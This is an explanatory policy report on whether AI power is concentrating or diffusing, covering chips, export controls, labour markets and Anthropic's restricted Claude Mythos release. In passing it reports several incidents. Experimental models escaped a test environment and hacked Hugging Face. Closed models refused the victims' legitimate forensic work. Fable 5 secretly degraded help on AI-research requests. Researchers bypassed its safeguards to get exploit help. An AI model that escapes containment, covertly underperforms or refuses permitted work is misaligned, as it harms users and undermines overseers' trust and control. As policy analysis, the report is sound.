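The centralization camp worries most about the parts of the supply chain with the fewest suppliers. Nvidia leads in chip design, and one manufacturer, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes the leading chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print the finest circuits. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), so suppliers can decide which customers to serve first.

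The hyperscalers have some of the same power over their customers. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst quoted in Network World, says they can influence prices, terms and availability because many customers have no alternative. Epoch reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% so far that year. It attributed the increase more to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI than to any abuse by the owners, but a university that needed the same chips still had to pay the higher price.

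The diffusion camp can reply that the owners have been willing to supply their competitors. Google rents chips to both Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year in total. xAI had built Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, for itself. American data centres even help Chinese developers. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread.

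Owners have a good reason to rent chips to competitors, because chips lose value quickly and earn nothing while idle. But they might stop if a tenant's model threatened their main business. SpaceX gave up relatively little by renting out its chips, since xAI was already behind. Anthropic has reduced the risk of losing access by renting from several owners at once, but few customers are large enough to do that.

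Some of Nvidia's customers now compete with it by designing their own chips. About three-quarters of Google's compute comes from its own chips, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. TrendForce's *2026 Cloud AI Outlook* (2025) found that the other large North American cloud companies were speeding up their own designs. This should weaken Nvidia's hold on the market, but it mostly transfers power to the companies that already own the data centres, and TSMC still makes the chips.

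Purchases by other countries spread ownership more. Nvidia attributed 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", its term for projects meant to give countries outside the United States their own AI capacity. The main customers were in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. These customers are better protected if an American cloud company raises its prices or ends a contract, but they still rely on Nvidia for replacement chips and on the US government for permission to import them.

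The leading developers are also starting to own more of the chips they use. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, writes that the laboratories are "becoming hyperscalers". This would make Anthropic and OpenAI less dependent on Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It would add two large owners, but also strengthen two companies that are already at the frontier.

### American export controls

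Since October 2022, the United States has tested how much power a government gains by controlling chips. That month it barred the sale of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China without a licence. Nvidia responded with the weaker A800 and H800, and a year later the government restricted those too. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new limits, but the government restricted it in 2025. By early 2026 officials had reversed direction and licensed exports of the H200, which is more powerful than the H20.

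A single export decision can change the balance of AI compute between countries. In October 2025 Adamson, Khan and colleagues, in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, modelled the effect of allowing exports of the B30A, a less powerful version of Nvidia's best chip. They estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 with no exports or smuggling, but less than four times as much with B30A sales. The Institute for Progress, the think tank that published the model, says President Trump refused to allow the sale.

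Smugglers have been getting around the export controls. Epoch estimates that they brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025, while Chinese customers had officially bought about 400,000 from Nvidia since 2022. Some of the evidence comes from trade statistics. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those two years, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Including smuggled chips would raise China's share of the world's compute from about 5% to between 7 and 13%. Chinese companies could also legally rent American chips in other countries, at least until early 2026, and Epoch's ownership figures do not count those.

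Another response was to build chips at home. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper. But in June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith cited an estimate that Huawei would make only 1 to 2% as much advanced AI compute that year as the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the best American chips to go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's to seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

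The controls have kept China's share of compute low, but Chinese developers still publish models only a few months behind the best American ones. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that the shortage had pushed them to get more out of each chip, and that Beijing was trying to build almost every part of the chip supply chain at home. This is some of the best evidence for the diffusion camp, because it shows that a large advantage in chips does not produce an equally large advantage in model quality.

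In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's main lead over China is its roughly ninefold advantage in compute, and that this advantage will become more valuable as AI does more of the work. If two countries have equally good models but one has nine times the chips, it can run about nine times as many AI systems working as researchers, office workers or military planners. On this view, a country whose models match the frontier on every benchmark can still be much weaker if it has far fewer chips.

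Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. If five American developers split nine units of compute equally, each would have 1.8 units, compared with one unit for a single Chinese project. The American lead in compute for training one very large model would then be much smaller, though the American companies together could still run far more copies of their models.

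The controls may also have a delayed effect. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects that, if current trends continue, training one frontier model will take millions of chips by 2030, which would make China's shortage harder to work around. It also warns American officials against declaring early victory, because Beijing is planning for a long contest. So far, the controls have shown that a government with power over chip supply can limit even a very large economy's compute for several years. A smaller country would have far fewer ways around such controls.

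### Training across many sites

If people could train a model on scattered chips connected by the internet, owning the largest data centres would matter less. The main difficulty is the amount of data the chips have to exchange. In one common form of training, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and calculates how the weights should change. All the groups then average their results after every step. With 10 billion weights at two bytes each, every group has to send about 20 gigabytes per step. The links inside a data centre can carry that quickly, but an ordinary 100-megabit connection would take almost half an hour.

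Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, from 2023, lets each group of chips train on its own for hundreds of steps before it shares the overall change in its weights. In tests with eight groups and small models, it worked as well as ordinary training while using 500 times less communication. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s across three continents.

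INTELLECT-1 showed that the method worked over the public internet, but at a small scale. Training it on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. That is roughly 1/1,700 of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which China's draft export rules begin to apply.

Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute, because separate machines can attempt the problems and send back only their answers. Prime Intellect trained a model of 32 billion weights this way in 2025, but it started from a model that Alibaba had already trained. Participants also need enough memory to hold the model.

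Large companies can spread training across sites more easily because they own fast links between their data centres. Google trained its largest first-generation Gemini model this way in 2023. Compute is already fairly spread out geographically. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 of the largest AI data centres, including some still under construction, had capacity equal to only about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. But a company that trains a model across several of its own data centres keeps the same control over it.

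Distributed training would be more useful to countries or universities that already have sizeable clusters but cannot afford a giant one. LeCun's Project Tapestry is based on this idea. To match the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, such partners would together need about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than CoreWeave owned at the time.

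## More than a billion users and a few suppliers

More than a billion people use AI, though few people will ever buy or rent a data-centre chip. Both camps accept that number and agree that a handful of companies supply most of the models. They disagree about whether wide use gives people power or makes them dependent.

### How many people use AI, and how often

In 2025 OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT, and Google reported 650 million monthly users of its Gemini app. Many people use both, so the totals overlap.

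Many people use AI at work, but often only occasionally. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites an August 2026 survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 53% of US employees used AI at least a few times a year, but only 32% used it often. Estimates of how many firms use AI vary more. In late 2025 nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey, many of them at large companies, said their organisation regularly used AI for something. The US Census Bureau, which surveys firms of every size, found fewer than one in five using it.

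### Where the 88% figure comes from

Three providers handle about 88% of American companies' use of AI through APIs, according to a widely repeated statistic. APIs are the connections that let a company's own software send requests to a model. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) uses the statistic to argue that companies depend too heavily on closed models. The number comes from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, whose annual report on AI in business (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Anthropic had 40% of the market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Meta's Llama, Cohere, Mistral and many smaller suppliers shared the other 12%.

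Menlo surveyed 495 American decision-makers in November 2025, all at companies already using AI, and asked how they divided their AI work among models. It then weighted the answers by the scale of each company's applications and checked them against published financial results. The report presents the shares as approximate spending, but it also calls the 88% a share of usage. Shares of spending and usage can differ a great deal. If a company sends half its tokens to a model that costs $3 per million and half to one that costs 10 cents per million, the first model accounts for 97% of the spending but half the usage.

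The trend is also hard to read. Six months earlier, Menlo Ventures (2025) had put the same three companies at a combined 77%, but that report measured usage, not spending, and surveyed only 150 people. The annual report's own figure for 2023 is 69%. OpenAI alone had 50% that year, but by 2025 it had lost nearly half of that share, while Anthropic's had more than tripled. Even so, the market was highly concentrated in 2025, when the three companies' shares alone added up to 2,770 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

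Both organisations that helped spread the statistic have an interest in it. Menlo has invested in Anthropic several times, including in a $3.5 billion funding round, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025). It benefits when Anthropic appears to be winning, though less obviously from the combined total. Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote the World Economic Forum article, works for Reflection, a company that signed July's open letter in favour of open-weight models. Reflection benefits if customers worry about depending on closed ones. The 88% is a reasonable estimate of how American companies divided their spending on models in late 2025, but it does not cover consumers or other countries and is now a year old.

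### Wide use and shallow use

The diffusion camp can reply that the number of suppliers is a poor measure of who benefits, because a student and a bank can use the same model. Menlo's data support this. Products brought in by individual users rather than purchasing departments received 27% of spending on AI applications, compared with 7% of spending on ordinary software. Startups also earned nearly $2 from AI applications for every $1 that established companies earned, which suggests that newcomers can do well by selling products built on other companies' models.

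This camp believes that AI's effect on society depends on how deeply people use it, and that depth of use grows slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore object to adoption figures that ignore hours of use. In one of the early surveys, in 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that generative AI assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours.

Companies had the same gap between having AI and relying on it. In late 2025 Tully and colleagues classed 16% of large companies' AI deployments as true agents, which plan, act and adjust to the results. Most of the rest called a model at a fixed point in an ordinary program. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the figure is probably higher now. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that organisations change slowly doesn't depend on AI being weak.

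### Why programmers still have jobs

Software engineering is a hard test for that argument. AI is further along there than in most professions, few regulations limit its use, and Menlo's survey found that half of developers were already using AI coding tools every day. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, accept the test and argue that their side's view holds up.

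They divide an engineer's work into three layers: *deciding* what to build, *executing* the plan by designing and writing the code, and *delivering* the result, which includes testing it and answering for it if it fails. AI has shrunk the middle layer. But even before AI, studies found that developers spent only 9% to 61% of their time coding. In research covering 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, AI agents increased the lines of code written eightfold, while software releases rose by only 30%.

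A little arithmetic shows why still better coding might add little. Suppose coding takes a fraction *f* of a project's time and AI makes it eight times faster. Output then rises by a factor of:

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/8)

A 30% rise in output requires *f* to be about 0.264. If AI then made coding instant, output would be 1/(1 − 0.264) ≈ 1.36 times the original level, a gain of 36% instead of 30%. The calculation is rough, since agents may write longer programs than people do, but it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that most of the gain from automating the middle layer has already happened.

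The outcome then depends on whether AI stays out of the other two layers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep moving up to harder decisions, because a decision that any firm can hand to AI no longer gives one firm an advantage over another. This assumes that people will remain better than AI at the harder decisions, which the other camp doubts. They also think that laws and professional norms can keep people accountable for what they deliver. That is a political choice, and competition may put those who make it at a disadvantage. They admit that nobody has good data on how often people leave AI unsupervised in work where mistakes have serious consequences.

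They are more convincing about layoffs. The payments company Block credited AI when it announced 4,000 job cuts in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was short of money. Snap cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs, after an activist investor had demanded savings. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had done so because of AI they were already using. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies to state on layoff notices whether automation was a cause. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said it was, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may under-report, since they gain nothing by disclosing it.

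Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI affects employment. They cite economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, who estimate that software jobs are still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than they would without AI. Employers prefer hiring less to laying people off, because layoffs mean paying severance and losing people who know how the company works.

### Dependence on suppliers

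The centralization camp can accept all of this, because a company can use AI in a shallow way and still be unable to replace its supplier. Tully and colleagues found that companies bought 76% of their AI applications in 2025, up from 53% a year earlier, and built the rest. Companies that build less have fewer employees who could manage without the vendor.

Competition has limited what suppliers can charge, but it does not guarantee that their rules will differ. Kostanyan gives an example from July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform where many developers publish open models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to reconstruct the attack, the leading closed models refused to analyse the records because their safeguards classed the work as hacking, so the staff turned to the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2.

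Kostanyan tells the story to promote open models, and it is a good argument for them. Several suppliers had adopted similar rules for sensible reasons, and those rules blocked the victim of an attack. The story also shows that Hugging Face had an alternative, though most companies have less expertise and would have found it harder to switch during an emergency.

### The intelligence curse

Customers of an AI company can at least take their money elsewhere. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) warns that workers could lose the only leverage they have, which is withholding their labour.

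The process starts inside large companies, with what Drago and Laine call "pyramid replacement". These companies typically have many junior employees and few senior ones, and hire new juniors every year. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that does a junior analyst's work for $10,000 a year. Few employers would dismiss all their analysts at once, since the system has faults and mass layoffs look bad, but they would hire fewer. As the systems improved, a recession or a poor quarter would give employers a reason to start dismissing juniors and then managers, until a few executives directed a workforce of AI agents. Companies that held back would lose business to cheaper rivals.

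The loss of political power comes next, because a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to look after its citizens. 80,000 Hours also describes this economic route. Drago and Laine compare it to what economists call the resource curse, in which the rulers of some countries rich in oil or minerals live on that revenue and neglect the population. They use the comparison to answer the objection that parents will always want human teachers. Even if parents do, they argue, those without incomes cannot pay, and the state would no longer earn a return from paying on their behalf.

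Their own examples suggest that the curse is avoidable. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources. Oman's sultan expanded public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand. Norway put its oil income into a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. What rulers did with the money depended on whether they had to fear or answer to their people. Losing economic bargaining power should therefore do the most harm where people already have little political power.

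Drago and Laine reach much the same conclusion and want stronger democratic institutions. They also want AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and eventually AI that individual users control, which most of the diffusion camp would welcome. Drago may have a business interest in this because he co-founded Workshop Labs. He describes the company's privacy-preserving approach to AI in the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025).

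### The missing jobs

Slower hiring fits both forecasts. Drago and Laine see it as the first stage of pyramid replacement, while Narayanan and Kapoor see it as the way employers normally adjust to a useful technology. The evidence would favour Drago and Laine more clearly if the losses spread to experienced workers, or if employers needed less labour overall.

The largest estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that supports retraining. Their report, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), finds that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown say the missing workers "aren't being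 laid off" and that employers never hired them. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of advertised vacancies in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. The share hardly changed across the economy as a whole.

The researchers warn that AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates rose and companies were reversing their heavy pandemic hiring. Both had begun to affect hiring by April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, so a national trend line cannot separate them from AI. RAISE US has a stake in the subject. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, as Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, and it started with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI.

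Payroll records are better for isolating AI's effect. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly data up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software company. They controlled for shocks to each firm, so a company that stopped hiring everyone when borrowing became expensive would not produce their result. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI still fell by 16% relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations was stable. The losses came mainly in jobs where AI replaces tasks instead of assisting with them, and they remained when the economists left out technology firms. Interest rates could still hurt some occupations more than others within one company, but this is good evidence that AI has made it harder for young people to start certain careers.

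Employers give a more positive account. The Strada Institute for the Future of Work's *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era* draws on a survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters. Among those whose organisations had at least explored AI, 46% said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% said they had reduced it, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). This need not contradict the payroll data, because the survey counts a small firm that hires two graduates the same as a bank that stops hiring hundreds. It also covers all entry-level jobs, not just those exposed to AI.

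AI could weaken workers' bargaining power without costing them their jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and measures their exposure to AI with records of what people ask Claude to do. Real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in the most exposed occupations, with no detectable effect on employment. The fall was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while top earners had no significant loss. Edlich and Slok suggest that employers are keeping the gains from AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the reverse, that employers mainly adjusted the number of jobs rather than pay. Until the two results are reconciled, neither is strong evidence about wages.

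The record up to late 2026 therefore fits the first stage of pyramid replacement and Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about equally well. The later stages have not arrived. Rike and Buchanan report that 32% of respondents to McKinsey's previous survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% now say it did.

The intelligence curse is even further off. Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. A shortfall of 1.5 million jobs in an economy that added 4.4 million others is far too small to end the American government's need for taxpayers. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants the government to act before that changes. According to Irwin and Brown, he would use the gains from AI to create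 jobs in caregiving and education instead of relying on cash payments, because people with several job offers can demand better terms.

### Decisions move to headquarters

Even people who keep their jobs may lose authority over how they do them. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and much of it is hard to put into words. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask whether this argument still holds if AI can collect and process that knowledge.

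Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in a chain. Each manager decides how much effort to put into learning the neighbourhood's tastes. A manager who owns the café has a reason to work hard, since the business would still be worth something if the manager broke with the chain. A headquarters that owns both cafés can coordinate them, which makes effort more productive. Two numbers describe the trade-off:

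- λ is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs the cafés together.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the part of that effort's value that the manager could get alone.

Apart from a term that is the same in both cases, the manager's reward for extra effort is proportional to λ/6 under central ownership and to 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership. Central ownership therefore gives the manager a stronger incentive when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this inequality holds. If a manager could get 20% of the value alone, the inequality would hold only if coordination made effort more than 1.6 times as productive.

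Hayek's point applies to the manager's knowledge. If nobody else can have that knowledge, headquarters gains nothing from owning a café, because the café is worthless without the person who understands it. Local ownership is then always better. AI can change this by writing the knowledge down. A distant office may learn from sales records and customer data which ice cream sells on which street, and a system trained on the best employees' work can pass on habits that they never explained. Once the knowledge can be transferred, who should be in charge depends on the inequality.

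Headquarters must also be able to use what it receives. If there are *N* cafés and it can process information about only *K* of them, central ownership is better when:

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés, a capacity of 20 and α still at 0.2, centralization would be worthwhile if coordination multiplied the value of effort by about 6. If AI let headquarters follow all 100 cafés, a factor of 1.2 would be enough. Centralization could also be worthwhile at smaller factors, since neither threshold is a necessary condition.

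The early evidence is mostly about older computers. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields used a program at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite in 1987, and central managers took over from store managers in deciding what each shop stocked. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of sales in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Other studies link heavy spending on information technology to larger firms, although the firms grew more in sales than in staff. This evidence makes the mechanism believable, but it does not show that AI has already moved authority upwards. The one test with a modern model is discouraging for companies that want to centralize decisions. Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in 2025, and it made some absurd decisions and no profit.

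Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several forces that work against concentration. Some knowledge is hard to record, such as how to read a customer's face or recognise a disease that appears once in a career. Distance can also keep decisions local. A rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth, because a radio signal can take more than 20 minutes to arrive. Competition rules, privacy limits and professional licences can have the same effect, and people may prefer a human judge. AI can also give people outside headquarters the knowledge held there. An independent café owner who can ask a chatbot about pricing, contracts and supply has less need to join a chain, though in their model this helps only where coordination has little value. They expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

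Brynjolfsson and Hitzig disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the knowledge that experienced workers have and cannot easily explain. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will keep engineers in charge of deciding and delivering, while Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI will gradually extract it. The stable employment of experienced workers in the payroll data suggests that employers still found this knowledge worth paying for up to September 2025. But employees now do more and more of their work through AI tools, and their requests and corrections leave a written record of knowledge that used to stay in their heads.

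## Claude Mythos and restricted access to the strongest models

Customers who depend on a few AI suppliers can usually at least buy those suppliers' best models. But in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and let only selected organisations use it because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

### From Project Glasswing to general release

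Anthropic called the restricted programme Project Glasswing. Its launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The launch partners were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers found them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and otherwise charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

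On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other AI companies to have equally strong models within 6 to 12 months, and wanted defenders to be ready by then.

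General release came a week later, nine weeks after the first announcement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one underlying model with two names. Anyone could use Fable 5, but separate AI systems called *classifiers* screened each request. If a request concerned cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered instead, and Anthropic told the user. More than 95% of sessions involved no switch. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, which had no cybersecurity block. Both versions cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

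On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards good enough for a general release. Only a week later, on 9 June, it announced that its own were ready. It had some outside evidence for this, since people hunting for rewards had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that switches off the safeguards altogether. The UK's AI Security Institute had, however, made progress towards one. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to release the model, because it had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before that announcement, as Goldman noted in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026).

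### Washington takes over the guest list

Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic backer and Glasswing partner. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same.

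On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models so that they could test the models and safeguards before release. OpenAI meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. For a short time, officials helped decide who could use the newest models from two of the three leading companies.

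Anthropic kept the two levels of access after the dispute. In November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are again the same model with different restrictions. By then security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos, the less restricted version, through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic still decides who qualifies, and by default it keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68% less than Mythos Preview cost in April.

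### How far ahead Mythos was

The case for restricting Mythos depended on whether it could do much that other models could not. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about vulnerability discovery (finding a weakness in software) and exploit development (turning a known weakness into a working attack).

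For exploit development, Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. People who had called the two models equal were using results from an early version of Mythos Preview or from tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

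The evidence on discovery was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that the model's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

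A seven-month lead in April meant that, if the trend held, other models would reach the same level around November, with an uncertainty range of July 2026 to May 2027. GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks sooner, after about five months. The restriction therefore gave defenders a few months' protection against automated attacks, but it may have given them much less of an advantage in finding the flaws.

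### A private company chooses

The centralization camp cares most that Anthropic chose who could use a powerful new ability first. Its launch partners included three of the five hyperscalers and the leading chip designer. Any sensible list would have included them, since billions of people rely on their software. Still, no public body had decided that a large bank should get the model before a small hospital, and the organisations left out had nobody to appeal to.

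The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that such restrictions concentrate control in a few companies and US agencies. It warns that officials could use export controls and model reviews to discipline a company they dislike. It also warns that foreign governments may turn to Chinese models if Washington can cut them off from American ones. It grants that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind.

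Anthropic could also use the model in its own research. At the June launch, it reported that Mythos 5 had made parts of its scientists' drug design work about ten times faster. Nine of the 14 proteins in one study yielded strong drug candidates, which Anthropic was investigating. Most outsiders who asked Fable 5 about biology got answers from Opus 4.8 instead. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that concentrating such abilities slows scientific progress. Anthropic later opened the biology version to selected researchers, as it had promised, but its own staff had a head start.

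### Howard's objection

The angriest dispute concerned AI research. In Fable 5's 319-page system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker help with some requests about developing frontier models, and that users would not know when this happened. Anthropic's reasons, reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison (2026), were that recent models could speed up their own development and that using Claude to build competing models already broke the company's terms of service. Anthropic wrote that enforcing the ban technically would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms."

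Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, answered that Anthropic had it backwards. He argued that to slow recursive self-improvement, the lab with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier research but should give everyone else access. The frontier would then stay where it was "by definition", and no lab would gain a dangerous advantage. Anthropic had instead kept its best model for its own research and weakened it for others, so the frontier would advance and the imbalance would grow. Howard added that he did not want to slow self-improvement and would rather open it to as many people as possible.

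Under his rule, the lead would pass from lab to lab, and progress would not freeze as he described. A rival in second place could use the leader's model to build a better one. The rival would then have to stop using its new model for research, and another lab could overtake it in turn. Somebody would also have to enforce the rule. Still, Howard's point about power is sound. Anthropic's reasons explain why it might not want to help reckless competitors, but not why its own use of the model for research, which Howard called the opposite of the safe path, would be any safer.

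Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Few customers would be inconvenienced, but those affected are the ones most likely to compete with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the suspicion that companies use talk of safety to justify monopoly.

Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible by openly sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8. According to Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the company said it had hidden the limits because users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. The apology addressed the secrecy but not Howard's objection, because Anthropic kept the limits and could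 still use its best models without them.

### A head start for defenders

The diffusion camp can answer that the restriction was brief. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic took less than three months to go from trusting a handful of organisations with the model to selling a public version. From 1 July, the public had the same model as Anthropic's partners for writing software, analysing accounts and most other work.

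Early access for defenders can also help people who never use the model. When a partner fixes a flaw in a web browser or an operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer. By early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said it had used Mythos Preview and other frontier models to do a year's worth of simulated attacks on its own systems in under three weeks.

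But finding flaws protects nobody until someone fixes them. War on the Rocks reported that developers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos had found. Anthropic agreed in June that checking, reporting and patching had become the bottleneck, and it was helping partners use the model to write patches. About 200 organisations had the most advanced tools, but Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need them. Saxe argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that blocking or downgrading security questions also hinders startups and independent researchers who build defences.

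Access to general ability therefore spread quickly, as the diffusion camp would expect, but official access to the ability that had caused the alarm spread much more slowly. Seven months after the first announcement, users still had to pass Anthropic's vetting for full access to it.

### Nonproliferation or resilience

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, published in May before the general release, Kapoor and Narayanan argue against relying on restricted access. They call this approach *nonproliferation*, after the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. That effort has been enormously expensive, but it can partly work because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, since the main techniques are well known and rivals can match the best models within months. Chips are a partial exception, but a shortage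 hinders training a frontier model much more than running a published one.

To keep a dangerous ability scarce, governments would therefore have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones. Society would then depend entirely on these restrictions for protection. They would fail if somebody found a much cheaper way to train models, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared other defences.

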